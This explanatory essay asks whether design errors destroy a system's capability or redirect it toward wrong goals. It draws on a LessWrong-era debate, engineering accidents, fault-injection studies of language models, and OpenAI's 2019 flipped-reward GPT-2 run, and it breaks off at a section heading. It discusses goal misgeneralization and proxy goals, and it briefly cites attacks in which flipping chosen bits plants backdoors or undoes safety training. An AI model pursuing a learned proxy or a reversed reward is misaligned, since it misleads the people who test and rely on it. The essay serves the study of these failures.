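# Do design errors usually destroy capability or redirect it toward wrong goals?

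## The claim that mistakes make machines fail rather than pursue wrong goals

A design error is a mistake in how people specify, build or train a system, as opposed to wear, misuse or attack. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since the 2000s about whether such errors usually destroy a system's abilities or leave them intact but direct them toward the wrong goal.

A manufacturing mistake can make a clock stop, or it can make the clock track the wrong time accurately. A clock with a badly cut gear might stop within an hour. If a clock in Paris was set to London time at the factory, its mechanism works as well as any other clock's, but it is always an hour behind, and a person who relies on it to catch trains will arrive an hour late.

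The stopped clock is an example of breakage, in which an error leaves the system unable to do anything useful. In redirection, the error leaves the system capable but serving an unintended goal, as with the Paris clock. Capability here means what a system can do well, whatever end it serves. A goal is the outcome that a system's behaviour reliably brings about across changed circumstances. It need not involve desire, so a thermostat has a goal in this sense.

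If design errors usually destroy capability, an AI with a mistake in its goals will mostly be too incompetent to do serious harm. But if errors often redirect capability toward wrong goals, a system's skill is no evidence that its builders got its goals right.

### Kruel's small target

In 2013 the blogger Alexander Kruel set out a case for breakage in ten numbered steps. Kruel was arguing on the forum LessWrong against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that had warned that a powerful AI with badly specified goals might take over the world. Merged where they overlap, the steps run as follows:

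1. Superhuman general intelligence, of the kind a self-improving program might reach, is a very small target and allows a very small margin of error.
2. Designed systems do not come to behave intelligently through unintended consequences, because unintended consequences are on the whole chaotic.
3. Taking over the world means hitting many small targets in large, unstructured spaces, so an AI able to do it will exist only if people intend to build something that clever and succeed.
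4. An AI that applies its intelligence to everything is easier to build than one that applies it selectively.
5. Such an AI will therefore apply its intelligence to the question of what its makers want, and will not be confused about the answer unless somebody meant it to be.
6. Dangerous AIs will then be, almost without exception, the ones that malicious people designed to be dangerous.

For the second step, Kruel gave the example of mathematics software, which will not prove a famous conjecture by accident if nobody programmed it to try. The fourth step concerns vague instructions. An AI told to produce a chair needs either the size and material or a way to choose them from endless possibilities. Kruel argued that with a poor measure of success, it will not know what to do, or it will search without ever settling on a good chair. In his view, a machine clever enough to be dangerous must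 be good at turning vague wording into exact plans. To misread its own instructions, it would have to suspend that skill for this one question, and somebody would have to do extra work to build in that restriction. Kruel concluded that an AI meant to be generally intelligent must "work as intended or otherwise fail to be generally intelligent."

Kruel also argued from the history of software, in which each generation has been better than the last at understanding and doing what people mean. Kruel asked at which version software would become superhumanly good at understanding what people mean but catastrophically worse than all its predecessors at doing it. Kruel conceded that a sudden jump from narrow tools to a self-improving "seed" program would change the answer, but rejected such a jump as impossible.

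### Loosemore's incoherent machine

Richard Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. The essay criticises several thought experiments, including one in which an AI told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore considers it contradictory for this machine to be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and yet believe that benevolence might consist in doing something to people violently against their will. Bill Hibbard had made much the same objection in 2006 to a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, in which an AI trained to recognise smiles fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that such an AI would have to be able to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

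Loosemore argues that such stories assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". The imagined machine understands that its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, that new evidence can overturn what it knows, and that it often has to cut its searches short. Yet it treats its planning engine's conclusions as beyond question. In an online discussion, Loosemore gave the example of a gardening AI with the goal of picking strawberries, whose planner concludes with certainty that it should use a flamethrower. The AI can predict that the kitchen will receive smears of charcoal, and it can hear the cooks protesting. If it knows its own design, it also knows that bad programming produced the plan, but it goes ahead anyway. Loosemore called it ludicrous to attribute this behavior to a superintelligence, and expected that a real system would detect the incoherence in its design and modify itself to be more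 stable and probably safer.

The argument is partly about architecture. Loosemore thought the disaster stories applied to one family of designs, in which a logic engine pursues goals written as explicit statements. The alternative was a system in which a very large number of weak constraints, including the goals, are balanced against each other, so that no single badly worded statement could control its behavior.

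In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Kaj Sotala, who had earlier defended MIRI's position, recast the argument as one about testing. Suppose programmers train an AI on a series of tasks: put the red block on the green one, turn off the lights, write a sonnet, explain why a line of it would not scan with "spring day" in place of "summer's day". Each task requires more guessing about what the programmer means. An AI that ignored enough context to read "make people happy" as "install dopamine drips" would have failed long before, for example by writing a sonnet when asked to move the blocks. Sotala accepted this part of Loosemore's criticism. It is probably the best version of the case that mistakes make machines fail, because it rests on a prediction about what developers would see rather than on the meaning of "intelligent".

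### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger, whose post had started the 2013 debate, replied to Kruel that "working as intended" is not all-or-nothing. The phrase conflates the programmers' true preferences, most of which they never spell out, with the objectives they write down and the code they end up with, and any of these can differ from the others. Every device that has failed to work as intended still had some of its intended properties, and a programmer who hits one small target may still miss the next. Bensinger also argued that "small errors will tend to kill Friendliness much more easily than intelligence", using MIRI's old term for having goals that are good for people.

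Bensinger also denied that anyone at MIRI had predicted a machine not intelligent enough to understand its makers. The prediction was that it would understand them, but that nothing in its design would make that understanding guide its actions.

Kruel had a good rejoinder, based on the embarrassing substitutions that autocorrect software makes. A program that made comparable mistakes in science or strategy could never outwit humanity, so the builders of a program that could must have removed such mistakes everywhere else. Kruel asked how they could then have failed only where failure is fatal. Bensinger's side answered that these are two kinds of mistake. A false belief is false whatever one wants and will spoil plans of every kind, whereas an unwanted substitution is a mistake only by the standard of what the user wanted. A system whose goal was to reproduce the output of today's autocorrect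 would have no reason to correct those substitutions.

That answer gives a reason for the asymmetry Bensinger asserted. Errors in capability cause failure at nearly any task, so whatever process improves the system tends to find them. Errors in the goal show up only when someone compares the result with what people wanted. But developers constantly make that comparison, and Sotala's ladder of tasks is one way to do it. So the size of the asymmetry depends on how much of the intended goal the tests cover, which neither side measured.

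### Where a goal sits in a trained system

The participants mostly pictured programs with goals written into them. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, large arrays of adjustable numbers, and nobody writes their behaviour line by line. Developers start with a specification, a formal statement of what the system should achieve, such as a test suite or a scoring rule. In reinforcement learning, the specification is a reward, a number that training is designed to increase. The network acts, the reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make high-scoring actions more likely. Repeating this cycle many thousands of times produces a policy, the rule stored in the network by which the trained agent chooses its actions.

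The reward function is a separate piece of code from the policy, so developers can delete it after training and the policy will act as before. An error about goals can therefore be in either one. The reward may score the wrong thing, or it may be right on every training case while the policy learns to follow a proxy, something that correlates with the intended goal in training but may stop doing so later.

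Suppose a developer trains a cleaning robot in rooms where all the dirt is dark and all the floors are pale, so removing dirt and removing dark patches earn the same reward. A customer then uses the robot in a house with a black-and-white rug. This difference between the situations in training and those in later use is called a distribution shift, and it can expose either kind of failure. The robot may spin in place or drive into the wall because its skill did not carry over to the new house (capability misgeneralization). Or it may cross the room, avoid the furniture and scrub the rug's black patches, still moving and cleaning competently but pursuing the wrong goal (goal misgeneralization).

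### Which premises evidence can settle

Kruel's first premise, that general intelligence is a tiny target with almost no room for error, is an empirical claim, and experience with neural networks counts against it. *What are the flaws in this AGI argument?*, an online discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), opens with the argument that no large engineering project has ever been free of mistakes and that one mistake in an AGI's alignment would make it unaligned. A reply calls the second claim the weakest because deep learning is notorious for working despite errors in the code. If training can succeed despite mistakes, capability is less fragile than Kruel supposed, but some mistakes about goals may also be harmless, contrary to the opening argument.

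The second premise, that competence is never an unintended consequence, is also empirical, and it is not generally true of trained systems. Sotala notes in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* that a learning algorithm with a modest job, such as judging whether English sentences are valid, builds an internal picture of many regularities in the world without anyone specifying it.

Even if a machine can outsmart people only when someone set out to make it intelligent, it does not follow that the machine will pursue the goals its builders intended. An error can redirect the machine's goals as long as it leaves the intelligence they built intact. In one real case, a flipped sign left OpenAI's 2019 language model fluent but led it to produce the kind of text its raters scored lowest.

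The step about selective intelligence depends on the system's architecture. Another participant in the discussion of Loosemore's essay pointed out that if the same software works out what people value and carries out plans, it is hard to see where the danger would come from, but if different software does each job, the danger is plain. Loosemore assumed the first arrangement, Loosemore's critics assumed the second, and each side thought its assumption too obvious to state. Reinforcement learning doesn't fit either arrangement neatly, because one network may hold both the understanding and the plans, while the score used to train it comes from a separate function that has no such understanding. Each system has to be tested to find out whether such a network acts on its knowledge of what people want.

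Loosemore's charge of incoherence is harder to test because it is partly about words. A reply in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* suggests that the doctrine is misnamed. An AI could be humble about its logical conclusions and still hold its goals fixed, so the assumption is closer to "goal infallibility". Under that reading there is no contradiction, because the belief "my programmers did not mean this" conflicts with a plan only if the system has a goal that depends on their intentions. Refusing to call such a machine intelligent, or calling it clever but not wise, doesn't change its behaviour. Loosemore's positive proposal still works, since builders could write code that checks plans against the programmers' stated wishes and halts on a mismatch. But they would have to get that code right too, and an error in it would also be a design error.

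Sotala's prediction about testing is the most testable part of the breakage case, and it seems right about gross misreadings. It is weaker for proxies, because a policy that follows a proxy passes every test on which the proxy and the goal agree. Sotala also raised this difficulty in the Degrees of Freedom Thesis, which holds that a system might learn humanlike values, show them in testing and later extend them in a direction most people would reject. Sotala gave the example of an acquaintance high on the psychopathy spectrum who had believed until rather late in life that people who cried when hurt were using a deliberate strategy to win sympathy. This wrong model of other people did not stop the acquaintance from being socially successful, even charismatic.

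### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

Besides breaking a system or redirecting it toward a wrong goal, a design error may have no visible effect, or it may leave the system pursuing the intended goal somewhat less well. These milder outcomes are probably both common, and an argument that ignores them will overstate how often errors cause whichever of the other two it favours.

| Outcome | Skill after the error | Result across changed circumstances | A clock with this fault |
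|---|---|---|---|
| Breakage | Gone | No useful result | Stops |
| Redirection | Intact or nearly so | The same unintended result, reliably | Keeps the time of another city |
| No visible effect | Intact | The intended result | Has a miswired alarm that its owner never sets |
| Mild degradation | Somewhat lower | The intended result, less exactly | Loses two minutes a day |

A single observation is rarely enough to tell these outcomes apart. At four o'clock, a clock that stopped at three looks the same as one that runs an hour behind. A second look twenty minutes later shows whether the clock is still running. Similarly, one bad answer from an AI system is compatible with every outcome except "no visible effect".

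Distinguishing lost capability from a wrong goal takes three checks. An investigator first measures skill separately from purpose, for example by testing whether a robot still steers around furniture or a language model still writes grammatical sentences. If skill has collapsed, the error destroyed capability. The investigator then repeats the trial under different circumstances. Mistakes that keep leading to the same result suggest a goal, while mistakes that vary widely suggest lost capability. Researchers who study game-playing agents have formalised this check. Finally, the investigator compares the result with what the designers wanted, which can be the hardest check when they never wrote that down in full.

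An error's category can also change with the setting. The miswired alarm has no visible effect until the owner sets it for an early flight, and the cleaning robot's error was invisible in every room with a plain floor. "No visible effect" therefore means only that no effect has appeared in the conditions tried so far, and some errors in this category would redirect the machine toward a wrong goal in other conditions.

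### What "usually" would require

A single well-documented case can refute the claim that design errors always destroy capability. Testing whether they usually do requires estimating what proportion of all design errors destroy capability, but nobody keeps a complete list of design errors.

Collections of published examples are misleading about which outcome is more common, because errors that destroy capability are less likely to be reported. A developer whose program crashes, or whose network learns nothing, fixes the bug and tells no one. A system that does something skilful and wrong makes a good story, and it is more likely to get past its developers and reach users because it appears to work. One participant in a 2020 online discussion of the OpenAI sign error had trained systems on the negative of the intended objective many times, and thought the likely result was a system that fails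 to learn at all. Runs like those seldom get written up the way the OpenAI run was.

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how far this can distort the picture. Take 2,000 errors, of which 1,900 cause breakage and 100 cause redirection, so that redirection makes up 5% of the total. Suppose that developers report one breakage in a hundred and one redirection in two. The published record will then hold 19 breakages and 50 redirections, and a reader will find redirection in 72% of cases. In general,

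published odds = true odds × (chance of reporting a redirection ÷ chance of reporting a breakage),

where the odds are redirections to breakages. In the example the ratio in brackets is 50. For real AI systems nobody knows it, so nobody can work back from the published cases to the true proportion.

The distortion can also run the other way, because a redirection that nobody notices goes unreported. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on the limits of trial and error, gives the example of a software executive who worries about errors and pays developers for changes that lower the error rate. This also rewards developers for hiding problems. When the measure of success is flawed, the errors that survive are disproportionately those it cannot detect, and these may never be included in anyone's collection.

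Apart from affecting which errors people hear about, developers' testing also changes which errors exist. *The bullseye framework*, an essay written against predictions of AI catastrophe, argues that development removes the flaws that hurt a system in its main domain and leaves the rest. Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories, for example, did not affect his chess. The essay concludes that an AGI will be flawed, especially at things nobody built it for, such as conquering the planet. A counterargument is that developers may well train for the component skills, such as strategic planning and getting people to do things. Whichever side is right about conquest, if development removes errors that reduce performance and leaves those that do not, then errors that redirect capability will make up a larger share of the errors in finished systems than of all the errors developers made.

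"Usually" has at least two readings. If every error from the first draft onward counts, including typing errors that stop a program from running, design errors very likely cause breakage most of the time. The answer is open for systems that people have tested, accepted and put to use, and this is the count that matters for danger. Later defenders of the breakage view have tended to claim less than Kruel did. A commenter in the 2020 discussions held that a serious flaw in an AGI design would most likely produce a system that does not work, and that another likely result is a system so obviously misaligned that its developers would see they must not release it. *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* claims only that flaws raise the level of ability an AI would need to subjugate humanity. Both positions accept that errors can redirect a system toward wrong goals, and both depend on an uncertain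 estimate of how often such a system would get past these obstacles.

To count outcomes fairly, researchers have to choose which errors to include before anyone knows how they turned out. A complete fault log from an engineering project comes close to meeting this requirement, if the engineers recorded unremarkable failures as well as dramatic ones. So does an experiment in which researchers deliberately introduce errors and report every run.

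## Engineering accidents and counts of software faults

Official accident reports are as selective as other published cases, but they describe in unusual detail how a single error affected a machine, including which parts kept working.

### The Proton rocket's inverted sensors

On 2 July 2013 a Russian Proton-M rocket carrying three navigation satellites took off from Baikonur, in Kazakhstan. It swung from side to side, tipped over and fell nose first with its engines still firing, crashing about 33 seconds after takeoff.

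The error was in how the sensors that measure the rocket's turning were mounted. Three of them covered pitch and three covered yaw, the turning of the nose to left or right. According to the space journalist Anatoly Zak's *Russia's Proton crashes with a trio of navigation satellites* (2013), a technician at the Khrunichev factory in Moscow mounted all three yaw sensors upside down in November 2011. Pins on the mounting plate should have prevented this, but with enough force the technician could fasten a sensor without the pins entering their holes, and the cables still reached the correct sockets. Electrical checks found nothing because every circuit worked. The investigating commission's findings, published in English by Russian Space News (2013), describe marks of force on three of the six sensors, similar to those left by a deliberate wrong installation. The news agency TASS quoted the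 head of the commission as saying that the sensors themselves "were in good order".

In flight, a controller compares the measured motion with the planned motion and swivels the engines to remove the difference. If the rocket drifts to the right, a correct sensor reports a right turn and the engines push the nose left. An upside-down sensor reports a left turn, so the engines push the nose further right. In a simplified model where the push is proportional to the measured turning rate, a small initial turn ω₀ develops over time t as

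ω₀ × e^(−kt) with correct sensors, or ω₀ × e^(+kt) with inverted ones,

where k is the strength of the controller's response. The unwanted turn dies away in the first case and grows in the second, and k sets the pace of both. A more responsive controller would have lost the rocket sooner.

The flight control system also compared its three yaw channels, so that it could reject a bad sensor's reading if the other two matched. All three were wrong in the same way, so the comparison showed no discrepancy. By 7.7 seconds after lift-off the engines had swivelled as far as they could, and at 12.7 seconds the onboard system registered a failure of the rocket. The engines kept firing because another safeguard blocks an emergency shutdown for the first 42 seconds, so that a failing rocket will clear the launch complex.

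Whether this was breakage depends on the level of description. The rocket as a whole broke, since it lost all ability to fly. Its controller still worked as designed, but it acted on an inverted measurement and so made every real turn worse. This consistent behavior is something like a wrong goal, but only weakly, because the direction in which it drove the rocket off course depended on the first disturbance. To fly competently to the wrong orbit, the rocket would have needed working yaw control and a wrong destination in its flight program.

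### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX bigger engines than the previous 737 and placed them higher and farther forward. In a few unusual situations, such as the approach to a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, meaning that air was meeting the wing at a steep angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down.

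A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repairer had miscalibrated the left angle sensor, so its reading was off by about 21 degrees. This was a maintenance fault, but design errors let a single bad reading bring down an aircraft. A review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), describes several of these errors. MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down, used one angle sensor although the aircraft had two. It reset whenever a pilot trimmed the nose back up and released the switch, and if the reading was still high, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabilizer a fixed amount from its current position, so repeated pushes could add up to more than the pilots could counter with the control column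 alone.

The systems that acted on the faulty sensor's reading did not malfunction. The software calculated the response that Boeing had specified for a high reading, and the stabilizer moved as commanded. The pilots felt the control column shaking, saw conflicting airspeed and altitude displays, and found the nose dropping again after they had raised it. An alert that would have told them the two angle sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional indicator. The aircraft could still fly. On its previous flight, with the same bad sensor, the crew had switched off the electric stabilizer trim and landed safely.

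MCAS does rather well on the test of whether a result recurs in changed circumstances, since the software kept bringing the nose down despite the pilots' repeated interventions. But it was responding to a false sensor reading, and a correct one would have stopped it. In the terms of the debate over Kruel's argument, the Proton and 737 MAX errors are closer to false beliefs than to unwanted goals, even though each machine appeared to be working against its operators. Boeing's repair fits this interpretation because it left the software's purpose unchanged. The new version ignores the sensors if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, pushes the nose down only once for each high-angle event, and stops at a limit that leaves the pilots enough control.

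### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because one of its servers kept trading when it should have stopped. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the sequence of events.

Knight's order router took each customer order, called a parent order, and sent one or more smaller child orders to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003, moved the counting step to another part of the program in 2005, and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 Knight's programmers reused Power Peg's activation flag for the new function that was supposed to replace it. A technician then failed to copy the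 new code to one of the router's eight servers.

Seven servers handled the next orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which sent out child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received that information. Over about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. The exchanges executed the child orders as they would any others.

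Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but staff generally did not read messages of that type. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building in an account that mixed trades from several sources, and could not quickly tell where it came from.

This is the nearest of the four accidents to redirection. The router could still reach exchanges and get orders filled, and it produced the same unintended result, too much trading, on order after order. The trading had no consistent financial direction, though. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stock in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of stock in 74 others, and the loss was a by-product of getting rid of these positions. Kruel had argued that unintended consequences are on the whole chaotic. Knight's router is a modest counterexample,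 because programmers had deliberately built its ability to trade, and that ability kept working after an error removed the rule for stopping.

### Ariane 5 and the unit that shut itself down

The European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight on 4 June 1996. The flight looked normal for 36 seconds, then the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement.

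The unit's software tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can only hold values up to 32,767. Engineers had reused the software almost unchanged from Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the number no longer fit. They had earlier identified seven variables that might cause this type of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed, wrongly in this case, that the values could never grow large enough to cause the error.

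The oversized number came from a procedure for aligning the unit on the ground, which served no purpose in flight but kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a requirement from Ariane 4. The error was fatal because the specification for handling errors required the processor to report any exception, store the details and shut down. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had already shut down in the previous 72-millisecond cycle. The main unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the rocket's steering computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limits, the airflow tore the boosters away, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

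So the reference units broke in the strict sense, the steering computer correctly processed meaningless input, and the rocket was lost. The inquiry board noted that the shutdown rule had switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment", and that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. If they had, the same overflow would probably have had no visible effect, since nothing in flight depended on the calculation that overflowed.

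The project's engineers had designed the shutdown rule for random hardware failures, where a healthy backup can take over. The rule is sensible for that purpose, and many programs halt on an error for similar reasons. But some breakage therefore happens because designers chose to make a system stop when a check finds an error, so a comparison between breakage and redirection will partly reflect how many such checks a system has.

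### Flawed requirements and failed components

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, distinguishes accidents in which a component fails from accidents in which the components meet their requirements but the requirements are wrong or incomplete. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that nearly all serious accidents involving software are caused by flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes.

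Ariane fits well, and the inquiry board made a similar point. The supplier of the reference unit had followed a specification that left out Ariane 5's trajectory, so nobody tested the unit against it. A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the problem. MCAS mostly fits too, with a miscalibrated sensor as the trigger. Knight's loss combines a botched installation with a missing requirement, since the company had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The Proton crash is different because the technician went against the design.

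In 1993 Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, analysed 387 software errors that engineers had logged while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft arose most often because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because developers had misunderstood how the software would interact with the rest of the system.

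The error log Lutz used is better evidence than a collection of accidents, but it covers only errors from integration and system testing. By then, programmers had already fixed most of the slips that stop a single module from running. Lutz also sorted the errors by cause and danger, so the study does not give the proportion that left the software working competently toward the wrong goal.

A flawed requirement can destroy capability rather than redirect it, even when the software meets the requirement. Ariane's requirement was for a healthy unit to shut down, and the unit did. Leveson's distinction concerns the source of an error, and the same source can lead to breakage or to redirection. Her claim does support the view that competent execution gives little protection against accidents, because the people who check software usually check it against the requirements.

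### Inserting faults on purpose

In fault injection, researchers deliberately damage a working system and record what happens. They first run a program undisturbed and save its output, then run it many more times, introducing a fault in each run. They sort the runs by whether the output is unaffected, the program crashes or hangs, or it finishes with a different answer and no warning. Engineers call the last outcome silent data corruption.

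Most of these experiments flip bits, the zeros and ones in which computers store numbers, to imitate the effect of radiation or unstable voltage. Although these faults are not design errors, they are useful here because nobody chose them to produce a particular result, and because researchers count every run, including those with uninteresting results.

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), Chai, Liu and colleagues injected faults into six small language models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters, while the models worked on tasks such as summarising text and solving arithmetic problems. They ran each model 4,000 times, with one to eight faults per run. With one fault, 21.7% of runs crashed or gave a changed output, compared with 85.6% of runs with eight faults.

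Those two percentages fit together neatly. If each fault has a 21.7% chance of causing trouble, and the faults act independently, the chance that at least one of eight does so is

1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 0.86.

So the faults seem, on average, neither to cancel each other out nor to make each other much worse. A system may tolerate any one random fault and still be very unlikely to survive many. Developers also make many mistakes in a large project, but they can find and fix those that cause crashes before making more.

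Most failures in this experiment were crashes. In a separate set of 3,000 single-fault runs per model, Chai and colleagues counted 200 silent errors. This is apparently the total for all six models, or about 1% of 18,000 runs. If so, crashes were roughly twenty times as common as silent errors. As the number of faults rose, crashes increased much faster than silent errors. Chai and colleagues suggest that many runs crashed before they could finish with a wrong answer.

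Decimal instructions accounted for 59% of the silent errors. Programs use whole-number arithmetic to work out where data sits in memory, so an error there often produces an address that does not exist and halts the system. The decimal arithmetic that makes up most of a neural network has no such check, because a wildly wrong result can still be a valid number.

The position of the flipped bit within a number mattered even more. In the common 32-bit format, one bit stores the sign, eight store an exponent that sets the scale, and the rest store the digits. Flipping a low-order digit bit led to a silent error in under 1% of runs, compared with up to 24% for the top bit of the exponent. Flipping that exponent bit can multiply a number by 2¹²⁸, and in one case it turned a value of about 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10³⁷.

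Flipping the sign bit was much less harmful, because later steps in the network often masked the change. A reversed sign destroyed the Proton rocket because every yaw correction depended on the same three sensors, whereas a language model's output depends on an enormous number of values, each with little influence. It is hard to predict an error's harm from its size without knowing how much of the system depends on the faulty part.

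The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three openly available language models on thirteen tasks. The models were more vulnerable while they processed the prompt and produced the first piece of the answer than later. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time and feeds each piece back in as input, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. Some early layers of the networks, however, corrected errors that had entered them.

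### Silent wrong answers and wrong goals

A system that crashes has clearly lost capability, at least temporarily, but a silent wrong answer is harder to classify because the system is still running and may look competent.

In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the stored parameters of several language models, raising the error rate in steps from one bit in a trillion to one in ten thousand. They gave the models competition mathematics problems or coding tasks. At low error rates, the faulty answers were mostly fluent and grammatical but contained contradictions, wrong derivations or loops. At intermediate rates, some answers to the mathematics problems mixed English with Chinese, and others stopped before the reasoning was complete. At high rates, the models produced fragments with little or no structure.

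For code, the change was abrupt. Once more than one bit in a billion had flipped, every faulty output consisted of malformed fragments. That is about 110 bits in a model with 7 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each. Commercial chatbots have also sent users garbled text, though for other reasons.

Early in this decline, the model writes fluent solutions with wrong results. The simpler explanation, based on the experiment, is that the damage reached the model's reasoning before its grammar. By the outcomes used for the clocks, this is degradation or partial breakage. It is easy to mistake for redirection because a fluent solution looks like the work of something that can reason but has pursued the wrong target. However, fluency is weak evidence that the model's other skills are intact.

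Chai and colleagues also defined errors broadly. They recorded a silent error whenever any part of the output differed from the undisturbed run, so replacing a word with a synonym would count. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) criticises earlier fault studies of language models for reporting how often faults change the output, or an overall error rate, without working out what fraction of the changes is harmful. The 1% figure is therefore more likely to overstate than understate the harmful silent errors in Chai and colleagues' experiment.

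A single wrong answer, even a harmful one, does not show that a system is pursuing a wrong goal, because the error may never recur. Suppose a flipped bit leads a model to answer 187 to a problem whose answer is 204. That error does not tell us what the model will answer next, and flipping a different bit might produce 12 or a page of repeated text. To identify a goal, a researcher would have to find that wrong answers across many different problems tend toward the same result, such as pleasing the person asking. The evidence would be stronger if the system found another way to reach that result when the first was blocked. Fault-injection percentages cannot show these patterns because they measure how often answers changed, not whether the changes favored a particular result.

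Knight's router passes the first part of that test, since it overtraded repeatedly and in many different stocks. It could not pass the second, because disconnecting the eighth server would have stopped the trading, and the program had no code for finding another way to continue. Ordinary software may not be capable of more redirection than this, since programmers write each of its responses in advance.

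A very small fault can redirect a neural network if somebody chooses the fault. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* cites attacks in which flipping a single bit planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, and others in which flipped bits undid the safety training of language models. These attackers searched for bits that would have the effect they wanted, but in the experiments with random faults, a single fault usually did nothing, and most of the faults that did something caused a crash.

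Undirected faults, then, usually do make machines fail, as intuition suggests. People's design errors are less random because they tend to occur in places that much of the system depends on, such as a requirement, a sensor mounting or a line of code that runs millions of times, even though nobody chooses them for their effect as an attacker would. A programmer who types a minus sign instead of a plus changes every number that line calculates, in the same direction each time, whereas a random flip of a sign bit changes one number once.

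## The flipped sign in OpenAI's 2019 language model

In 2019 a sign error of this kind reversed the goal of a training run at OpenAI. Researchers were teaching GPT-2, an early text-writing model, to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy tone, but a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. The model then learned to answer every prompt with sexually explicit text, which human raters had been told to score very low. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

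Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described the incident in a single paragraph near the end of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They wrote that a flipped reward would usually produce incoherent text, and called the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The same error can therefore either break a language model or redirect it, depending on a second term in the training score, the KL penalty.

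### How the training worked

GPT-2 had already learned to predict text from web pages and then from a collection of books. For each excerpt from a book, it wrote four continuations of up to 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a paid rater chose the most positive and happy one. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored higher. When the signs were right, training with 5,000 comparisons produced a model whose continuations raters preferred to the original GPT-2's in 88% of cases. In one sample, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, and the constable stands up and smiles at them.

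The raters also had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. This probably explains why the reversed model produced explicit text rather than text about sad subjects such as funerals. Raters often disagreed about tone, and two of them picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The rule about explicit text required less judgment, so the reward model could learn it more easily.

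The raters may even have made the result worse. In some of the project's runs, people rated new output while the model trained, and the researchers regularly retrained the reward model on those ratings. In a video script about the incident, *the true story of how gpt 2 became maximally lewd*, Jai and Writer (2024) describe a feedback loop in which each low rating made the reward model better at recognising explicit text, and the flipped sign meant that the language model was rewarded for producing it.

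### The reward and the KL penalty

The number that training was meant to increase had two parts:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is a continuation and r is the reward model's score. The model in training writes y with probability π(y|x), and the starting model writes it with probability ρ(y|x). If training has made a continuation ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the model loses 2.3β points for writing it. The average of this logarithm over the model's own output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. A larger β penalizes this movement more. In the sentiment task, the researchers adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near 10, which allows a typical continuation to become about 22,000 times as likely as before.

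The raters' job was to judge style. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty for diverging from GPT-2 to keep the text coherent and on topic, so most of the training pressure toward good English came from that penalty.

For a given prompt, the policy with the highest average score has a simple form:

π*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the average score of any other policy π gives

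β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no policy can beat π*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the result as tilting the starting model toward high-reward responses. π* multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward. An output that GPT-2 almost never wrote will therefore stay rare unless its reward is very high.

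### A toy case with three outputs

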